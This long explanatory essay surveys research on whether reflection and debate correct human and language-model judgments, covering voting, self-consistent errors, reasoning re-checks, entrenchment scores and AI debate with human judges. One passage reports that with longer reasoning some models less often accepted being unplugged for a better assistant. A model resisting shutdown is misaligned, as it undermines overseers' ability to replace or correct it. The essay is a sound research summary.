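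Yu and Opfer tried another kind of help, drawing each row of the table as a line shaded to show what share of the cities or patients had got better or worse. People got a little under two thirds of answers right with the lines and a little over a third with the table, a 75% improvement. The lines helped whether or not the correct answer suited people's politics. Each participant saw both formats in turn, but the published averages are again for groups, so they show that the lines prevented mistakes, not how often individuals corrected their own.

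Prompting people to consider alternatives may also work, at least for able people. In Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before they answered. Highly numerate people were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation even when it contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman conclude that numerate people were biased when they came up with an answer themselves, but not when they assessed reasons for it. This bears on neither *a* nor *b*, because the participants considered the alternatives before answering, not after. But it does suggest that someone could think privately for a week without noticing a mistake she would have recognised at once if she had seen the right answer beside her own.

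The woman in Cardiff could make the same mistake with her collision figures. Because England has many more roads than Wales, collisions there might fall by a larger number but a smaller percentage. She will probably notice that the raw numbers are misleading if she favours the speed limit, but she may not if she opposes it. In that case, seeing the percentages side by side would help her more than thinking longer about the raw numbers.

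### Second thoughts about headlines

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, tested the effect of further thought without any added help. They showed 1,635 people true and false news headlines. Participants first judged each headline under time pressure while keeping something else in memory, which left them little capacity for reasoning. They then judged the same headline again without either constraint.

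After rethinking, people believed the false headlines less and the true headlines about as much as before. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about which headlines to believe as much as they had at first. Reflection improved accuracy without hardening political loyalties, contrary to what motivated numeracy would predict.

This experiment bears on both *a* and *b*. On second thoughts, more people stopped believing false headlines than started believing them. For true headlines, about as many people stopped as started. These net changes favour repair, although averages do not show how many individuals switched in each direction.

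The design also favors reflection because it first makes people judge badly. Participants who answer within seconds while distracted will make careless mistakes, and they will catch some of them with a minute of ordinary thought. The woman in Cardiff had presumably thought about the speed limit and the lottery before reaching either verdict. She has fewer careless mistakes to catch in her second week of thinking, so *b* for that week is probably lower than the experiment suggests.

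### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Even without an answer key, researchers can find some moral mistakes by asking the same thing in two ways.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in 1981. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same result, only 22% of another group chose it. If one of the programmes is the right choice, nearly half of the participants must have been wrong, because the average share who chose correctly across the two descriptions was 47% if the certain programme is right and 53% if the gamble is. Someone who thinks either choice is acceptable can reject this conclusion, but must still accept that many people's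 preference depended on the wording.

Philosophers might be expected to do better, since they spend their working lives on such cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested them on a version of the disease problem and on trolley cases, in which one person's death would save several others, and varied the order of the trolley cases. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may judge diverting a trolley towards one person more harshly than someone who considers the diversion first, although the order has nothing to do with what is permissible.

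The wording and the order both substantially affected the philosophers, as much as they did academics in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce either effect, though it is a sensible way to try to avoid them.

They also asked participants about their expertise and whether they had already held a stable opinion on the issue. People who reported a stable opinion were just as susceptible to the order of the questions as people who did not, and specialists on those very questions were just as susceptible too. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use stability as a sign of good moral judgment. If a stable opinion came from having considered a problem from every side, the order of two questions should hardly have affected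 it.

The experiment still does not provide a value for *a* or *b*, because each philosopher saw only one wording and one order, and the people who had to reflect were different from those who did not. Reflection may have changed many verdicts in both directions. The results do rule out, at least for a short pause in an online survey, that reflection mostly removed the mistakes that wording and order had caused. The results also rely on people's own reports of stability, and someone may sincerely report a settled opinion that she would not have given a week earlier.

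Months of discussion with colleagues might help more than a pause, but the philosophers had already had years of it. A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that no one had told them that their own answers were inconsistent. If a philosopher saw her answers to both wordings side by side, she would have to change one to be consistent, but consistency alone would not determine which.

### When thinking makes opinions more extreme

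In the evidence so far, further thought has at worst failed to help people, but older research suggested that it pushes their views further apart. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. All of them read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not.

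Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted and more convincing, and both said they ended up surer of their original position. With equal numbers on each side moving equally far in opposite directions, the evidence would have made the students no more accurate on average.

Later work supports the finding that people judge unwelcome studies more harshly, but it suggests that reading such studies does not usually push people further from them. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found that people said their views had become more extreme, as Lord and colleagues' students had, but comparisons of their attitudes before and after showed little sign of it. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment. The experiments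 found no evidence that contrary information pushed people further towards their original view, even in conditions chosen to favour that result.

None of these experiments bears on *a* or *b*, because the researchers did not score whether the participants' views about deterrence were correct, and a student who goes from fairly sure to very sure of her answer has not changed it.

Abraham Tesser studied a purer case of reflection, in which people received no new evidence. In a 1973 experiment with Sadler, participants formed an impression of a likeable or an unlikeable partner. Some then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner judged the likeable one more favourably, and the unlikeable one less favourably, than the distracted participants did. Tesser found similar effects with opinions on social issues and reviewed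 them in *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (1978). He argued that a person's existing impression guides what she thinks of next, so her new thoughts tend to agree with it, and she may reinterpret facts that don't fit.

This is the simplest form of entrenchment, because the person has learned nothing new. It also fits Koriat's model, since the person keeps drawing on the same pool of considerations.

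Tesser's experiments do not measure *a* or *b* either, because nobody knows how likeable the partner really was. But they show how reflection can make a judgment seem stronger without testing it. If thinking only moves people further in the direction they already favour, nobody changes sides, so *a* and *b* are both zero and every judgment survives, correct or not. The woman in Cardiff may have leaned slightly towards the lottery on the first day and feel certain of it after a week of thinking alone. Unless she considered something during that week that could have changed her mind, her new certainty adds nothing to the case for drawing lots.

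## Whether language models that keep their answers are right

A person who reconsiders a question after a week may remember their first answer. A language model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers, and a researcher can count how many agree. Many models also write out their reasoning, so the researcher can find where a model first reached an answer and read what came next. The written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, but it does show whether the model changed its answer along the way. If the questions have known answers, the researcher can use both the repeated answers and the written reasoning to test whether stable answers are more often correct.

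The models that researchers tested in 2025 were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the error rates they measured are out of date, and the patterns in the errors may be too.

### When a vote among samples helps

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a sum right on one run and wrong on the next. A common remedy, called voting, is to ask the question several times and take the most frequent answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared single answers with the most frequent of five. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, voting raised accuracy from 81% to 99% on arithmetic and from 87% to 94% on school maths problems. On a test of judging which of two replies is more helpful or harmless, it raised accuracy only from 48% to 49%.

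Much of this difference probably comes from how mistakes are spread across the possible answers. A sum has many wrong answers, so two runs that go wrong will rarely agree. When there are only two options, all wrong runs give the same answer, and the vote follows the jury calculation, in which a majority is no more accurate than a single juror if each juror is right half the time.

Choi and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the vote almost always picks the model's most probable answer. The correct answer doesn't need a probability above 50%. It only has to be more probable than each of the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The guarantee applies once the number of samples exceeds

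*K* / Δ²,

where *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the lead of the most probable one. Here that means more than 100 samples, or more than 400 if the lead were only 10 points. But if one of the wrong answers had the 40%, taking more samples would make the vote more reliably wrong.

### Errors that never vary

Some mistakes hardly vary from run to run. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. This definition is strict, since a wrong answer that a model gave nine times in ten would meet it only about a fifth of the time.

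In a test of nine models of different sizes on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors, which recur across samples, stayed about level or rose slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore exposes a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors in a hundred questions and a large one makes 12, and that six of each are self-consistent. Disagreement among samples would reveal 24 of the small model's 30 errors but only six of the large model's 12.

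Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting wrong answers. They measured how often a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method based on disagreement among samples scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on ordinary errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost by definition, since errors that never vary leave no disagreement to measure. A more informative result is that asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with scores falling from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

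Using a second model helped detect self-consistent errors, where a sixteenth sample from the original model would have added nothing. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such errors, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This somewhat eases the worry that models trained on similar text will share their mistakes, although Llama may have got some of the other questions wrong in a different way, or only on some runs. When Tan and colleagues combined signals from inside the original model with signals from a second model reading the same answer, detection of self-consistent errors improved for all four models they tested. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the detection score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with Llama3.1-70B as the second model.

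### What models do after their first answer

Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they give a final answer. They often reach an answer partway through, then check a step, try another method, or state the answer again. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in eight such models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 attempts from each model. They used another model to mark every point where an answer appeared, and human checkers agreed with about 94% of its markings in a sample.

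More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The 2% understates how often reflection corrects wrong answers, because it is a share of all re-checks, and most of those followed an answer that was already correct. Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers gives a fairer picture. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages, and *b* is again the chance that reflection corrects a wrong answer.

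| Model | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Lowest possible *b* | Correct among answers kept, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 90% |

All eight models started above 50% accuracy and improved on average, which is possible only if *b*, the chance that reflection corrects a wrong answer, was greater than *a*, the chance that it spoils a correct one. Keeping an answer was therefore evidence that it was correct, though perhaps weak evidence. About 29% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning came after its first answer, and on these figures, learning that the model had kept an answer might have raised an observer's confidence in it by only three percentage points.

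These figures leave out mistakes a model caught before stating an answer, so they understate how much checking helps. They also vary by test. Accuracy fell after the first answer in three of the 40 combinations of model and test, and the models typically re-checked more often on easier problems.

Training didn't make the re-checks much better. Kang and colleagues trained two models on examples containing either one stated answer or six. The six-answer examples raised final accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of that came from better first answers. They also varied how many of the examples showed reflection fixing a mistake. In every case, the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4–6% of the time.

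Maths problems have one right answer, and a model can check an answer by substituting it back into the problem. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task: writing new trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models were not allowed to copy existing test items. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

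Only 23% of the models' first questions met the rules. The models then had to explain what was wrong with each failure and try again, which brought the total to 44%. The researchers had already picked out the failures, so the models could not spoil a good question, and the experiment could not measure *a*. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% broke the same rule as the first. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that many of the successes came from trying again rather than from understanding the fault. The exact rates are uncertain because other models did most of the marking and agreed only moderately with human markers, but a model that writes a sensible criticism of its answer and then repeats the fault has only appeared to reflect.

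### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to count the fruit. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, which left little room for improvement. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to around 85–90%.

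In their reasoning, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them. They also went wrong when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. One question included the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, but models only had to say how many rooms there were. They recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it instead.

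Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. When they sampled five answers to each question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit task with five distractions fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. When they told the model how long to reason, it showed no such drop, so some of the long answers may have been long because the model was already confused. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, which makes it more likely that the extra reasoning itself caused some of the decline.

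These results don't show that long reasoning is generally harmful. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests however long the models reasoned, and the researchers had designed or chosen their tasks to expose failures. The effect of longer reasoning can also depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models that lost accuracy or gained nothing from longer reasoning until training rewarded the reasoning process itself.

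Another of Gema and colleagues' tasks suggests that giving a model something outside its own reasoning to check against can correct a drift of this kind. Models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. When the researchers included 16 real students with their grades as examples, it kept relying mainly on hours of study however long it reasoned.

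Some questions in the study had no answer key. In one, the model read that its developers had built a better assistant and would unplug it, and had to say whether it was okay with that. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers to questions of this type that accepted the shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3. Anyone who wanted to know each model's considered view would have to decide how much reasoning to allow, and the accuracy figures from other tasks wouldn't help them decide.

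### Predicting a change of mind from where it began

The Martingale Score can be used on such questions because it needs no answer key. He and colleagues, whose study appeared in December 2025, calculate it by fitting the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error,

and taking the slope, β₁. A positive slope is a sign of entrenchment.

They tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from three areas:

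- In forecasting, models estimated the chances of events that had not happened when their training data ended.
- The value questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.
- In paper review, models read the abstract and reviews of a research paper and decided whether a conference should accept it.

Each model answered with no special instructions, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations in which models reasoned step by step, and in 48 the slope was statistically significant. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from paper review under the prompt to argue for the existing belief.

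The average score was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on value questions. Each score is the slope for a single step of reasoning, and the effect can compound over several steps. Suppose a model gives one claim a 40% chance and another 60%. After five steps, the 20-point gap grows to 33 points if the slope is 0.103 at every step, and to 24 if it is 0.037. Telling models to think critically made hardly any difference, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 when they were given no instructions.

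He and colleagues measured the models' beliefs indirectly, by having GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and give its own probability for the claim after each step. The score may therefore partly reflect how easily one-sided text persuades GPT-4o. Other models and two human raters gave similar probabilities, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, so a quirk of GPT-4o is unlikely, but readers in general may respond this way. An error in the other direction is also possible, because if GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high by chance, its next rating will tend to be lower, which pulls the slope down.

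A positive score can also come from a model correcting its underconfidence. If a model starts at 60% on claims that turn out to be true 80% of the time, it should become more confident. The increase would be predictable, but it would improve the model's forecasts. To tell this apart from entrenchment, researchers need to know which claims were true.

In forecasting, more predictable changes of belief mostly went with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a model gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Combinations of model and prompt with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with forecasts slightly better than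 answering 50% every time, and a score of 0.04 with forecasts slightly worse. Even so, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so a model can lean towards its first opinion and still become more accurate.

### Why a good score cannot certify a value judgment

Martingale Scores were highest on the value questions, where nobody can calculate a Brier score. He and colleagues infer from forecasting that entrenchment probably makes judgment worse there too. This is reasonable, but their own results give some cause for doubt. In paper review, where the answer key was the conference's decision, they did not show a link between the Martingale Score and accuracy. They suggest that such decisions are too noisy to use as an answer key. When two committees at another conference assessed the same papers independently, their decisions correlated at only 0.58. Any answer key for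 value questions made from people's opinions would probably have the same problem.

Even a perfect score would show very little, because a model that never changes its beliefs, like the man who stays 90% confident through every argument, scores exactly zero. The score also leaves out β₀, the part of the change that doesn't depend on the model's starting confidence. If a model's reasoning adds 10 points to its confidence in every claim that favours younger patients, the direction of the changes is predictable, but the slope is still zero. And because the score covers a whole set of questions, changing too little on some can cancel out changing too much on others.

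A high score is more useful than a low one. If a model has a high score on similar questions and moves from 60% to 75% for the lottery as it reasons, its starting point may account for part of the rise. The woman in Cardiff should not treat that part as support for drawing lots. But if the score were low, she still couldn't conclude that the model's reasoning about hospitals was sound.

### Models that read one another's answers

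A model can also revise its answer after seeing other models' responses. Two theoretical papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether this helps.

Choi and colleagues describe each model as holding a tally for every possible answer. The model picks an answer with probability proportional to its tally, reads the group's answers, adds one to the tally for each, and picks again. Suppose five identical models each start with a tally of six for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which changes each model's tallies to nine and six and leaves its chance of being right at 60%. If all five start out right, that chance rises to 73%, and if all five start out wrong, it falls to 40%, but such changes cancel out on average.

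The same result holds for a model that reads only its own previous answer and treats that guess as evidence. As its tally grows, each new mark matters less and its opinion settles, but the model is no more likely to be right than when it began. Its Martingale Score would also average zero, a perfect score, because its beliefs have the martingale property exactly.

The experiments mostly fit the theory. On school maths problems, Llama3.1-8B alone was right 74% of the time. A vote among five independent answers was right 87% of the time, but a vote taken after the models had read one another's answers for five rounds was right only 78% of the time.

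Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that models that exchange answers do better than a vote on their first answers. In their theory, a question has several possible interpretations, and the true one makes a correct answer most likely. The models use Bayes' theorem to infer the interpretation from the question and all the models' answers. The proof assumes, among other things, that at least one first answer comes from the true interpretation and that the question fits the true interpretation better than any other.

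A small calculation shows how much the last assumption matters. Suppose seven models start undecided between a right interpretation and a wrong one. Each correct answer doubles the odds of the right interpretation, and each incorrect answer halves them. The table gives a model's confidence in the right interpretation after it reads all seven answers.

| Correct first answers | Question favours the right interpretation 3 to 1 | Question favours neither | Question favours the wrong interpretation 3 to 1 |
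|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 60% | 33% | 14% |
| 4 of 7 | 86% | 67% | 40% |

When three answers are correct, a vote would give the wrong result, but the models eventually adopt the right interpretation if the question favours it. When four are correct, a vote would give the right result, but the models abandon the right interpretation if the question is misleading. Hu and colleagues assume that every question favours the right interpretation, as in the first column.

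The two papers disagree about whether a correct answer influences models more than a wrong one. According to Hu and colleagues it does, because the question supports the correct answer. In Choi and colleagues' model, every answer counts equally, whether right or wrong, and the question has no further influence. Choi and colleagues note that exchanging answers would be worthwhile if models were biased towards the truth. When they used the answer key to stop models from abandoning correct answers, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Without a key, they could only bias models towards the majority's answer, which was more accurate than ordinary exchange but, on average, slightly less accurate than a plain vote.

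Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the tilt exists for some models and tasks but not others. Exchange beat voting in 15 of their 22 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in six, though many of the differences were small. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 78% to 82% on one test and lowered Llama3.1-8B from 82% to 74% on another. On JudgeBench, one of the tests, groups of seven usually ended with all seven models right or all seven wrong after a couple of rounds, and their agreement alone did not show which. If seven models came to agree about the hospital lottery, nobody could say which column of the table the question belonged in.

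### Two sides that both expect to win

Confidence is no better a guide when models argue against each other. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 three-round debates between different models on policy questions. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two models' estimates should add up to about 100%.

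The models' average confidence that they would win was 73% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, and 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished more than 75% confident. In another set of debates, each model faced a copy of itself and was told its chance of winning was exactly 50%, but average confidence still rose from 50% to 57%.

A model can be confident that it will win without believing that its side is correct, and instructions to argue for one side may encourage optimism. In an earlier study, human college debaters, who also have to argue for the side they are given, put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The rise in the models' average confidence is harder to justify than the high starting point, because each model had read its opponent's objections by the last round.

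## Whether hearing both sides corrects a judgment, and whether the correction lasts

The models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates grew more confident as they argued, whichever side they were on, so their confidence could not help anyone decide between them. The debate itself might still help, because a person thinking alone mostly goes over considerations she already has in mind, while a debater has good reason to raise the ones she has missed. Researchers have tested this on factual questions by asking people for an answer before and after they hear both sides.

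### Two experiments with human judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. They then chose between two specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the first was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The second was that it funded exploratory research into such flights and then gave up. The first is true, but someone who thinks that no such aircraft ever flew will probably prefer the second.

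Ninety-two of these judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 judges had a consultancy instead, in which they could question a single model that argued for one statement, true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale compared with 58 to 68.

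Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The AI debaters could cite sources, and the judges could ask them questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

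Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The improvements given in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate, while it made sceptical judges five points more accurate.

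### What it means to keep an answer after a debate

Both papers report enough about changes of mind to calculate *a* and *b*.

| | Right at first | Correct answers spoiled (*a*) | Mistaken answers repaired (*b*) | Right among answers kept | Right among answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | 11% | 35% | 49% | 83% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51% | 44% | 41% | 50% | 47% |
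| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% | 15% | 45% | 73% | 63% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61% | 31% | 46% | 67% | 48% |

In both experiments, debate corrected mistakes about three times as often as it turned correct answers into wrong ones. Keeping an answer after a debate was therefore evidence that it was correct. Keeping one after a consultancy was weaker evidence in the COVID-19 experiment and no evidence in the other.

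The last column of the first row is based on only 23 changed answers, 19 of them right. However, Carro and colleagues had two more groups read the debates before a discussion. After reading them, the 127 judges in one group changed 11% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 34% of their mistaken ones, almost the same rates as in the first group. The 105 judges in the other group changed 26% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 35% of their mistaken ones.

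These averages combine groups of judges with very different results. Among the 92 who only read a debate, those who started with the true general belief were right in 27 of the 39 answers they kept. Those who started with the false one were right in only seven of the 30 they kept. Debate corrected about a third of the mistakes in each group, but the second group had made twice as many to begin with, so the answers it kept were still mostly wrong.

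The effect of hearing both sides also depends on how sure a judge was beforehand. In the COVID-19 debates, judges with low initial confidence abandoned 62% of their mistaken answers, while those with high confidence abandoned only 33%. Both groups abandoned correct answers at about the same rate, 12% and 13%. If a judge kept an answer after the debate, the odds that it was correct were therefore 2.3 times as high as before for an unsure judge and 1.3 times as high for a confident one.

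The rules may have made the truth easier to defend in Carro and colleagues' debates. A debater defending the false specific statement had to stay consistent with the false general one, so in the aviation debate it had to argue as if nobody had ever made supersonic passenger flight work. Anyone who remembered Concorde could reject that. A debater allowed to make a smaller false claim might have misled more people.

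The researchers also tested whether debate corrects the general belief as well as the answer. They had 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers, because these judges were about as accurate as those who answered the question they had seen debated. But the rise was not statistically significant, and the groups were so small that the true difference in accuracy between them could be well over ten points in either direction.

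### AI judges, alone and in panels

AI models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. The order of the arguments caused many of Gemma's errors. After the debate, it was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

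Most of these models already knew the facts, so Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was an extreme case of entrenchment. With a false belief, it answered 26 of 198 questions correctly before the debate. After the debate, it got 23 of those wrong and corrected only 13 of the other 172. Of the 162 answers it kept, three were right. With a true belief, it kept 178 answers, and 173 were right. Its answers were highly stable in both cases, and that stability mostly reflected the belief in its instructions. Some of this may be obedience, since Carro and colleagues told the model to answer from the assigned perspective, though they also told it to change its mind if it met strong enough reasons. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20% after the debate.

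The researchers then let panels of AI judges discuss each debate. In three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the true belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the correct answer 18% of the time. In seven-judge panels, the figures were 17% and 9%. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive, but the difference between the two rates was not significant once they corrected for the number of tests. There is much stronger evidence that judges move toward the majority. In the three-judge panels, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%.

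Panels of different models with different personas did better. With seven judges, minorities that were wrong switched to the majority's view 28% of the time, while minorities that were right did so 11% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the personas.

Discussion did little to improve people's accuracy either. After reading a debate, groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Combining votes worked better. Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

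### When one person can convince a group

On some problems, a single person with the right answer can bring a whole group round. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". In the simplest version, which Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon set out in 1955, a group solves a problem if any one of its members can. If each of *n* members has a chance *p* of solving it, the group's chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

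The best-known example uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must someone turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil found that only 9% of students solved a problem of this kind alone, but 75% of groups of five or six did. A majority vote among five such students would be right less than 1% of the time. If groups of five succeeded whenever at least one member could solve the problem alone, 38% would succeed, so some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had reached alone.

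Someone who understands the puzzle can show the others why they are wrong. Nothing on the back of the 4 can break the rule, but a vowel on the back of the 7 would. The others can all check this by imagining turning over the cards, so they don't have to trust her.

In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed the conditions for this kind of demonstration. The group must share a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic or logic, and have enough information to use it. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right solution when they see it. The member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to show it to them.

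A question with a provable answer can still fail the third condition. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, all with objectively correct answers. A model discussed some of them with each participant for up to five minutes and argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. Arguing for the right answer helped only when participants had been very confident in their own answer. In one conversation, a human adviser used faulty reasoning to persuade someone of the right answer.

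Participants had to see the correct answer after each conversation to learn which models to trust. With that feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the two models were about equally persuasive. A few minutes of explanation evidently did not let most people tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

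In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, where a single model argued for one answer and could cite sources, the model was more persuasive when that answer was true. It convinced judges who were wrong of the truth 75% of the time, but it also convinced judges who were right of a falsehood 51% of the time.

If the woman in Cardiff misreads the collision counts, a friend can show her the mistake, but no friend can show her a mistake about the lottery, because she and the man in Toronto have no shared system for deciding how much a year of life should count.

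In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged AI debates before an AI judge on 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They recorded which side won but had no way to check which side was right. Models won more often when they defended the view they had stated beforehand, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model that sincerely held a mistaken view would have the same advantage when defending it.

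### After the conversation ends

Both experiments with human judges of factual debates recorded the judges' final answers in the same session as the debate. Neither included a later follow-up, and no other experiment on AI debate appears to have included one. If only 40% of the changed answers among the 92 debate judges lasted, and the rest reverted to the judges' first answers, accuracy would drop from 57.6% to 48%.

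The closest evidence on duration comes from people who heard an AI system argue for one side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. In the first of two main studies, these people's belief fell 16.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than that of people who discussed something else. Their belief was almost unchanged ten days and two months later. The result would hold even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

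Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that most participants still believed the theory after talking to the chatbot. Only 27% fell below the midpoint of the scale. A researcher who recorded only whether people believed the theory would count most of the others as stable, even though their confidence had dropped.

The advantage of AI correction over more ordinary methods may also fade. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people discussed a misconception with an AI tutor, read a textbook passage, or chatted with an AI about something neutral. After ten days, belief in the misconception was 12 points lower in the tutor group than in the textbook group. After two months the gap was eight points, which could be due to chance, but both groups still believed the misconception less than the neutral-chat group did.

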